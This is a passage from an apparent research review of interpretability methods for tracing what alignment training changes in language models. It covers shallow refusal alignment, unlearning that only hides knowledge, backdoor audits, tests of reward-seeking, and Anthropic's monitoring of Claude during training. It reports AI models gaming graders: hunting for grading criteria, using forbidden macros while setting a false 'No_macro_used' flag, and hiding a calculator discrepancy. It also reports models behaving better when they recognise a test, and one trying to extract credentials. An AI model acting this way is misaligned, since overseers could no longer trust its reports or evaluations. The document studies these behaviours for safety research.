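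The poor SVD result contradicts the November comparison less directly than it might seem to. Bao and colleagues computed the SVD on the query and value matrices in attention, the only ones their LoRA adapters changed, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan's original method uses the matrices that write to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan also designed their method to flag unusual inputs, not to give a whole model a single score. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only whether a telling word appears near the top of a list, and a reader still has to judge what the list shows. The strongest directions of a weight difference can therefore contain a good clue even if they don't provide an automatic test for harm.

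TRACE has the advantage of using reference models with the kind of change it is meant to detect, but it did badly when the change was of another kind. On models with a backdoor that produces toxic text, its AUROC was 0.23, so it usually rated the backdoored model as less harmful than the clean one. Adding backdoored models to the references raised the AUROC to 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the SVD score. Reference models are therefore good for checking a specific suspicion, but much less suited to finding a change nobody has thought of.

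### Narrow training is unusually easy to read

Most of the successes described so far come from models that learned one narrow thing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the study that introduced ADL, warns that such models may be much easier to read than the models developers release.

The researchers suspected that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words slightly more likely everywhere. To test this, they took three models trained on false facts and replaced the part of their activations along δ with the base model's. This worsened all three models' predictions of the fine-tuning documents. It also improved two models' predictions of ordinary web text, which suggests that the trace was harming them outside their narrow subject.

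Diluting the training data with unrelated documents removed most of the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts, the auditing agent could no longer reliably name the topic. In a small Llama model, dilution also weakened the false beliefs, which may explain some of the lost trace. The other two models kept more of what they had learned.

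ADL detected little or no trace of ordinary chat training. The researchers also compared narrowly tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as before, so the short round of narrow training had masked the much broader chat training.

Broad alignment training covers thousands of subjects, and the main thing its examples share is a manner of answering. An average over random text may therefore have no single subject like "cake" to pick up. The problem also affects research on emergent misalignment, which relies heavily on narrowly tuned models. Six of the 33 models in the ADL study were of this kind, and a direction that stands out clearly in them might not stand out if the same misbehaviour had arisen during ordinary training.

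Other methods work better with diluted data. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining beat ADL at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. When Bao and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on 10,000 varied instructions, TRACE scores still rose with the share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. The repaired crosscoder and the audits of OLMo, Qwen and Llama also revealed interpretable changes in chat models that developers had trained for general use.

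None of these studies hid a small change inside a full alignment run and then tried to find it without knowing what it was. Someone auditing a released chat model faces this problem, because the difference from the base model includes everything the developer did after pretraining. Developers who save a copy at each stage, as some do to diff their own models, have far less to sort through because they can compare consecutive copies.

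## Does alignment training reach the mechanism it is meant to change?

Comparing a model before and after training can reveal what changed, but not whether training changed the right thing. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop helping people break into computers, and the model now refuses such requests. The training loss can be equally low whether the model lost its tendency to help or kept it and learned to begin with an apology whenever a request resembles the training examples.

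Three tests help show whether training reached the intended mechanism. First, the new behaviour should hold on requests unlike the training examples, and in the middle of a response as well as at its start. Second, the old tendency itself should have changed, so that restoring a few components or briefly fine-tuning on something else does not bring it back. Third, the behaviour should not depend on whether the model recognizes a grader. A model can pass one test and fail the others. For example, DPO made GPT-2 much less toxic, but it bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them.

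Whether training succeeds also depends on its aim. Developers use refusal training to change what a model does with its knowledge, so it can succeed even if a model that refuses a chemistry question still knows the answer. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, so it has failed if the model still has it, even if the model scores well on unlearning tests.

### Why refusal training acts mostly on the first words

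A typical safety-training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. SFT adds up a separate loss for every token of the refusal. If the model assigns probability p to a token, that token's loss is −log p, and the gradient pushes up its score before softmax with strength 1 − p. Tokens that the model already expects therefore change it very little. The table shows these values for a short refusal, using invented probabilities for a base model with no safety training.

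| Next token | Probability in the base model | Loss | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| cannot | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

This base model rarely starts a response with a refusal, but once it has written "I cannot", it completes the refusal almost automatically. The first two words receive 80 percent of training's total push. Training can therefore remove most of the loss by changing how responses begin, while leaving the model's behaviour later in the response mostly unchanged.

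In 2024, Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow safety alignment. They found that safety training mainly changes a model's output probabilities for the first few tokens, and that even a base model tends to keep refusing if its response starts with a refusal. Likewise, a model that has started a harmful answer may not return to refusing, and people have used this to get around safeguards.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned the argument into a theorem. Its main assumption is that, for every response in the training data, there is a position after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, for any ε however small. At those late positions, the gradient of the output probabilities is smaller than

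C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the scores before softmax respond to the weights. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2C, and with ε = 0.0002 it is 0.02C. Each training step weakens the assumption slightly. But Lyu and colleagues prove that if the learning rate is low enough, the late probabilities stay within a chosen distance of the base model's throughout training, with either SFT or DPO.

The condition on the learning rate is strong because the permitted rate shrinks as the number of steps grows, which caps the total distance the weights can move. If early positions are no more sensitive to the weights than late ones, keeping the late probabilities within 0.01 of the base model's also keeps the early ones within about 0.07, but refusal training has to change the early probabilities much more than that. The proof assumes that the model learns the opening words, and it covers only plain gradient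 descent. Under Adam, a weight that affects only late tokens could move about as far as any other, provided its small gradient kept the same sign.

Lyu and colleagues also checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They call the result a soft version of the assumption because the later probabilities are nearer to 0.5 than to 1. At an average probability of 0.5, each late token still gets an average push of 0.5, and a 50-token refusal has far more late tokens than early ones, so the total push from late tokens could easily be larger. It may still have less effect, because training on late tokens mostly affects wording. Wording varies between refusals, so those pushes partly cancel out, whereas nearly all the pushes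 from the opening tokens are towards refusing.

### How shallow is it in practice?

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the output probabilities of an aligned Llama 3.1 8B with the base model's at each position in responses to harmful requests. The KL divergence between them was about 1.8 at the start of the response and fell to about 0.5 later. The paper attributes the decline to weaker gradients at later tokens, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

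The decline fits shallow alignment, but we would expect some of it anyway, because both models are continuing the same text, and any two competent models will tend to agree more about what comes next as that text gets longer. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, and they treat this count as a sign of incomplete training. It fell from 45 to 35 over the course of responses to harmful requests, but it also fell from 30 to 25 for harmless ones, so safety training alone can't explain the decline. The count is also highest at the start of a response, where we wouldn't expect incomplete training because training changed the model most there.

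We can also test how much depends on a few words by interfering with them directly. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with its chat version and picked the 50 tokens whose average probability rose most in responses to harmful requests. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. They then raised the scores of these tokens at every step of a response, or blocked them entirely, and did the same with random tokens.

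| Change | Harmful responses, 50 chosen tokens | Harmful responses, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Scores raised by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Tokens blocked | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on a small set of tokens. But blocking all 50 tokens lowered the share of safe responses only from 66.5 to 58.5 percent, which suggests a weaker dependence. Raising a token's score by 5 multiplies its odds by about 148. Doing that to "I" and a comma at every step might make responses incoherent and therefore harmless. Random tokens are a weak control because most are so rare that multiplying their odds by 148 has little effect. Words as common as the boosted tokens but unrelated to refusal would be a better control.

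A model that continues a harmful response instead of refusing may still represent the response internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn every 25 tokens in harmful and harmless responses. Linear probes on the activations at that marker distinguished the two with more than 99.5 percent accuracy in models from several families. Probes on the last word of the response did worse. Inserting the marker also made many of the better-aligned models stop and refuse, so in those models the information about harmfulness can affect the output.

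This suggests that shallow training often fails to connect recognizing harm with acting on it. The recognition itself may depend little on alignment training, because the probes worked almost as well in a DeepSeek model that seldom refused even after the marker. Running the probes on base models would show how much of the recognition comes from pretraining.

### Training a model to reason about safety

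If training acts mostly on opening words because the rest of a refusal is predictable, one remedy is to train on less predictable responses. In deliberative alignment, a stronger model writes its reasoning about whether a request breaks a safety policy and then an answer, and the model in training learns to imitate both. This reasoning is specific to the request, so more of its tokens should produce a useful gradient than in a stock refusal.

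In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) accept from earlier work that deliberative alignment is deeper, and study the unsafe behaviour that survives it. They used reasoning from seven teacher models to train six student models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The students learned to reason about safety but did not apply that reasoning consistently. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time.

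The unsafe answers also seemed closer to the base model's behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang ran each response through the student before and after training and compared the activations at the last token. The activations were more similar for unsafe responses. Choosing the response with the least similar activations out of eight reduced the rate of harmful answers by 28.2, 31.3 and 35.4 percent on three benchmarks, while choosing at random changed it by less than 3 percent. The selection still helped after a further round of GRPO, so RL had not eliminated the difference.

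They conclude that the unsafe answers come from the base model. That is plausible, but training taught the students to write safe answers, so those answers will differ from the base model's output wherever the unsafe ones come from. Choosing the least familiar response also lowered accuracy by 7.6 percent on school mathematics and 11.4 percent on a test of general knowledge. The results are good evidence that unsafe behaviour can survive training on safety reasoning, but weaker evidence about how deep that training goes. Testing its depth would require a comparison with ordinary refusal training at each position in a response.

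### What fine-tuning leaves underneath

The idea that fine-tuning covers old abilities instead of changing them predates most of this work. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested it in 2023 on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where they knew which abilities pretraining had given the model. After fine-tuning the models to behave differently, they looked for the original abilities by probing activations and pruning weights. Fine-tuning had rarely altered those abilities and had usually added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. A few steps of further training on a related task brought the old ability back.

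In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues described one form the wrapper can take. They compared SFT, DPO and unlearning on artificial data and found that all three made small changes to MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Suppose a matrix doubles every input, and the second coordinate is large only for unsafe requests. Subtracting twice the input's second coordinate from the output's second coordinate turns (0, 1) into zero but still doubles (1, 0). This change has rank one and doesn't affect inputs whose second coordinate is zero. But the protection works only if an unsafe request produces activations that point in the expected direction. If the model does not recognize a request as unsafe, it processes it as before. They found supporting evidence in Llama 2 7B and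 Llama 3 8B, although the most controlled tests were the artificial ones.

Two studies from Anthropic's fellows programme, published in November 2026, looked for the same thing in individual neurons of larger models. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to understand by what each adds to the residual stream. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is involved in questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other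 layers.

If a neuron's meaning is fixed, a researcher can tell what fine-tuning did by checking which neurons became more or less active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of base models with those of fine-tuned versions that had learned backdoors, broad misalignment or traits from seemingly unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

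The main numerical evidence for this comes from a blind audit described in detail in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers collected 68 LoRA adapters, 58 of which gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as belief in a false fact. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
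|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| All of the above, and neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings rely on what the neurons did before fine-tuning, so they would have misled the auditor if fine-tuning had given the neurons new roles. The rise from 61 to 75 percent is therefore indirect support for reuse. However, LoRA may make reuse more likely than full fine-tuning would. The auditor model also graded its own answers, though it had the true training descriptions to check them against.

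### Unlearning that hides the answer

Reusing old neurons is harmless when the aim is to teach a new behaviour, but in unlearning it may leave the old knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models trained with various methods to forget material on cyberattacks. The usual test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. A model that has forgotten the material should score about 25 percent by guessing among the letters A to D, and some of the models did score about that.

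The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Low scores on the usual test reflected a failure to pick the right letter more than a loss of knowledge.

The report in 凤凰网 describes two ways the answers disappear. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, the middle layers appear to compute the answer, which is then suppressed near the output. Gradient ascent (which raises the loss on unwanted text), NPO, SimNPO and TAR all did this by increasing the activity of neurons that are active on every kind of text. The increase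 was usually 3- to 50-fold, and several hundredfold for TAR.

The interventions are the strongest evidence. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. Two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's activations in one consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. A single direction can block or restore answers, but it is too simple to contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the knowledge must have survived elsewhere in the weights.

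Ranking answers by probability is less conclusive on its own. A correct answer may read more naturally after the question than the wrong ones, so a model never trained on the subject might also rank it first more than a quarter of the time. Testing such a model would give the right baseline. The nine models that did better on this test may not have forgotten the material either, since a strong enough disruption could hide it from this test too.

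Other work had reached a similar conclusion without examining models' internals. Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that fine-tuning an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts restored its accuracy on others to 88 percent of the original level, even though nobody could deduce the second set of facts from the first. Microsoft Research's controlled study *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that models could pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions.

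Facts may be difficult to remove completely because they are so widely distributed. For 15 of the 18 facts in the first neuron study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. After they changed the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The neurons mostly represented related concepts, and a neuron like the one for "John" is used to recall harmless facts as well as dangerous ones. Deleting that neuron would damage both kinds of fact, whereas suppressing the final answer leaves the harmless facts intact and still passes the usual test.

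### Does the behaviour depend on a grader?

A model can behave well throughout a response, even on unfamiliar requests, and still do so for the wrong reason. RL rewards whatever a grader scores highly. As long as the grader gives high scores to what users want, a model that learns to do what its users want will behave the same as one that learns to do what it predicts the grader will score highly.

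*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what the model believes, using fine-tuning on invented documents that state the belief as fact. Teaching the model only the grader's preference would leave its motive unclear. If it learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore give the grader and the users opposite preferences. The table shows how often three hypothetical models would use list comprehensions after training on each version of these preferences.

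| What guides the model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own habits | 90% | 90% |
| The grader | 90% | 10% |
| The users | 10% | 90% |

The belief is in the weights, not the prompt, so the test questions can look ordinary. This makes the method useful even with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

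The researchers applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. So RL can strengthen a tendency that alignment training would then have to remove. Ordinary evaluations might not reveal whether alignment training had removed it, since they also have a grader. The result does not show how safety training would have affected the tendency. Later versions may also have absorbed the invented documents more thoroughly, which would make any preference based on them look stronger. Checking how firmly each version believed the documents would help rule this out.

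In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues proposed an explanation for how such traits spread in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful responses. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times, and so can a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If they come evenly from 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced only ten times, while the general habit can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

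This is a problem for developers, because varied data is also the usual remedy for behaviour that fails outside the training distribution. Variety would also favour, for the same reason, a general habit of serving the user. Whether the model learns that habit or one of pleasing the grader would depend on how often the grader's preferences and users' interests differ in training, and on which one is rewarded when they do.

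### Choosing the location in advance

The methods so far look for the effects of training afterwards. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead decides beforehand which weights each training example may change. It multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the example x and the weight w:

change in w = −α · m(x, w) · ∂L(x)/∂w

If m is zero, the example does not change that weight. A developer could let examples about pathogens update only one small region of the network, then delete that region after training.

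Labels will never be complete, so some pathogen examples would go unmarked and update the whole network. A model whose output is a + b shows why this may do limited harm. Both weights start at 0, and the unwanted skill is to output 10. Labelled examples train only b and raise it to 9. An unlabelled example then produces an error of 1 instead of 10, and raises both weights by 0.5. Deleting b leaves an output of 0.5. Without routing, both weights would have reached 5, and deleting b would have left half of the skill. Once one part of the network supplies the answer, the other parts get little gradient to learn it. The same effect makes alignment shallow, but here it is useful because it limits how much of the unwanted skill remains after deletion.

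Cloud and colleagues found that routing localized abilities even when they applied it to only some of the relevant data, and that deleting the chosen region removed an ability more robustly than training the model to suppress it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a model on English Wikipedia, routed biology into its own weights and then deleted those weights. When some labels were wrong, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering the data did, for the same loss of other knowledge. Relearning the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, a common unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model.

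Gradient routing therefore does well on the test that most of the 23 unlearned models failed, but the developer has to choose the region and label the data before training. A classifier can recognize biology as a topic, but a labeller could not easily say which examples teach sycophancy, because it can affect the tone of almost any response. Cloud and colleagues came closest to alignment training when they used routing in RL to confine different behaviours to different modules, with oversight for only some of the training. The experiment used a simple simulated world, where the desired and undesired behaviours were easy to tell apart.

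## What developers have found inside their own models during training

Most of the studies so far used open models, for which outsiders have at most published snapshots from a few stages of training. A developer can save snapshots throughout training and also has the training data, so it can look for the cause of a behaviour in both. Anthropic has published several such analyses of its Claude models, mostly in system cards, the testing reports it releases with new models.

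### Features that grew during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others. They then ran both models on several sets of text and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had risen. Four of the sets were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions.

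| Test set | Feature that grew most |
|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Fake or suspicious content |
| Blackmail | Machine-generated text |
| Research sabotage | Fake or suspicious content |
| Financial crimes | Sexual roleplay |
| Sycophancy | Explanatory and technical language |
| Ordinary chat questions | The beginning of a user's question |

The feature for fake or suspicious content was also among the top five on the other two honeypot sets. Features for fictional content and for discussions of AI safety grew too. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model increasingly recognized these scenarios as tests. On most of the sets, the features might have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. The researchers ruled this out on the synthetic honeypots by measuring activations only on the prompts.

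The full rankings are more mixed. The ten features that grew most on the synthetic honeypots include ones for refusal language, JavaScript code and the colons after field names in structured data. The researchers chose which features to study further based on their apparent meaning, and they wrote the labels for the four main ones by hand. On ordinary chat questions, the largest changes were in features for the format of a conversation, similar to the earlier crosscoder results for Gemma. Features hardly changed on pretraining documents.

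Other features became less active on the honeypots, including one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. The model may therefore have behaved better in tests because it recognized more of them, or because its tendency to act out a misaligned character weakened. A ranking of features can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

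To find out whether recognizing a test affected behaviour, the researchers steered the final model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were features related to fakery, fiction, simulation or AI safety. The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and one describing it as real.

| Test set | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions, with steering |
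|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but for some directions it caused no misaligned actions. Steering along ten random features at the same strength also caused none, so steering at that strength is not enough by itself to cause misaligned actions. Even with steering, the model took misaligned actions less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11 percent of the synthetic honeypots and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios.

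On the synthetic honeypots, steering sometimes raised the early snapshot's rate of misaligned actions above Claude Sonnet 4's. The same steering had less effect on the final model, so Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that the model had become better at recognizing evaluations and was "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". They conclude that the tests were measuring awareness of evaluation, not alignment. The experiments support a weaker claim. The effect varied between test sets, and Anthropic points out that it doesn't require strategic deception, because noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

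Anthropic also acknowledges that a direction might represent both recognition of tests and good conduct, so suppressing it would weaken both. The researchers consider this unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' apparent meanings refer to ethics. Features that grew just as much in training but have nothing to do with tests would be a stronger control than random features.

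The researchers also had some evidence that the features affect behavior without steering. They sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot on the synthetic honeypots. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations distinguished aligned from misaligned responses weakly, but better than chance. From all this, Anthropic infers that the growth of the feature for fake or suspicious content probably contributed to the fall in misaligned actions.

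"Partly" could still mean very little. As in Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the researchers chose steering strengths based on the size of the effect, so the steering may have been much stronger than the change that training produced.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

The same researchers also compared the models' outputs. Like Diff Mining, their method subtracts one model's token scores from another's, but it then uses the difference to generate text:

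amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to −1 gives the old model, 0 gives the new one, and 1 doubles the difference between them. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, one of which would begin a remark about being tested. If training raised that word's probability from 1 to 10 percent, doubling the difference in scores would raise it to 55 percent. A behaviour that might otherwise take many samples to find would then appear in about half of all samples.

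When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, the model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its response. In one case, only the amplified model called the scenario a test. Anthropic suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. But amplification can make even a slight tendency common, so this is stronger evidence about the direction of the change in outputs than about what the unamplified model represented.

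Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes responded to a user's factual mistake by offering "a reality check", which Anthropic attributes to the training against sycophancy. Developers could use the method this way to see where a trend in training might lead, although further training would not necessarily produce the amplified model.

### Monitoring activations during reinforcement learning

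Comparing snapshots of a model shows what training has already changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, reports that researchers also used a four-step process to look for training episodes that might teach the model something unwanted.

1. Find sparse autoencoder features for chosen concepts, such as deception, reward hacking and distress.
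2. Regularly sample transcripts from post-training and record each feature's highest activation on each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the top 1 percent compared with a reference set.
4. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and discard innocent cases, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept, then review the most worrying groups by hand.

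The third step alone would produce many false alarms. With 50 unrelated features, for example, about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The method therefore relies heavily on the Claude model's filtering. It would also miss any behaviour that activates none of the chosen features.

In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug in the training environment left it with no tool to delete them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so.

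The second episode shows why a developer might look inside a model during training. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so a grader might well have rewarded it. But if the model represented this as breaking an implied rule, the reward could have taught it to ignore such rules more generally. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used the features' activations as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to avoid activating them without changing its behaviour.

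### A feature that works in both directions

The researchers sometimes used gradient attribution to pick out features that might affect a behaviour. The simplest attribution score, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation. They then tested features by steering. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for the credentials. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model searched less because it more often stopped and called the task unsafe. Weakening the feature also made the model search less, but it carried on with the task by ordinary means.

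If steering a feature in either direction reduces a behaviour, the unsteered model is near a peak, where the slope is close to zero. Gradient attribution relies on that slope, so it could give a low score to a feature that strongly affects the behaviour. In other settings, moderate steering made the misaligned action more frequent, while stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, so that weak steering makes the action more salient and strong steering triggers a refusal.

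This makes it hard to interpret a feature that grew during training. The growth could have made the misbehaviour more likely or less likely, depending on how active the feature already was.

### What post-training did to transgressive actions

Anthropic also tried to find out how post-training had affected misaligned actions. The researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misaligned action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the pretrained model, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The pretrained model already produced many of these behaviours.

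The comparison has two biases. Anthropic notes that the opening part of a transcript may already contain subtle misbehaviour, which the pretrained model would tend to continue. That would make the pretrained model look worse. But the transcripts came from cases where a post-trained model had misbehaved, so they favour finding misbehaviour in the final model. Repeating the test on transcripts chosen because the pretrained model had misbehaved would show how much this second bias matters.

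The researchers had difficulty tracing these changes to particular features. The same feature often affected behaviour differently at different stages of post-training. There was also no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation changed and how strongly steering along it affected behaviour. If a feature's contribution to a behaviour is its activation multiplied by its effect per unit, for example, the contribution can change even when the activation stays the same.

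| | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in post-training | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Final model | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The feature originally increased the behaviour but now reduces it, because training changed how later layers respond to the feature. Someone who knew only the feature's original effect and that its activation had grown would wrongly expect more of the behaviour.

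Vectors for rigorous and careful character traits were more active in the final model than in the pretrained one, and steering an earlier version of the model along these vectors made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. This is consistent with the modest fall in destructive actions but does not fully explain it.

Searching the training data was more productive. In some cases, the researchers found the source of a behaviour just by searching for its characteristic phrases or commands. They concluded that training examples that had reinforced very similar actions explained at least some of the unwanted actions better than a general change inside the model did. This supports the view that behaviour should be traced to data, although text search has the same limits as OLMoTrace and favours explanations based on similar training examples.

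### From an activation to a mistake in the data

A text search requires some idea of what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that can suggest one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training minimizes

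‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The verbalizer learns by RL, which gives higher rewards for closer reconstructions of the activations. Both models first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which helps keep the descriptions readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began writing in it. In the Russian case, they portrayed the user as really a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the Russian references began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

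This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the SFT data into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could lower its loss by guessing the user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched for such examples and found them. The explanation is convincing because they predicted this unusual kind of data before finding it. Retraining without those examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

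The descriptions are much less reliable in detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false claims about the text the model is reading, and the rate of false claims did not fall during the NLA's training. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

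One such check involved a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude Opus 4.6 used it but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers tested this with an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each feature contributed to an answer. The graph confirmed it and showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the calculator's result.

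During training, Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. An NLA's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned misleading a grader, although nothing the model wrote did. Anthropic did not test whether this apparent reasoning affected what the model wrote. In another episode with similar descriptions, the researchers found no sign of a feature for graders in the sparse autoencoder, which they suspect was too small to have learned one.

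### Why developers now want causes

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to understand models completely. Its aims include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier.

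Lindsey gives two main reasons. First, Claude and other AI systems have taken unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. Second, written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

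Outsiders can check little of this work. They could test the same methods on open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs for several. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison of Claude's snapshots or search its training data. The company that trained the models also chose which cases to publish. The language-switching case shows that developers can trace a behaviour to its source, but not how often they succeed. Developers could make the success rate clearer by listing every behaviour they tried to trace, including the failures.

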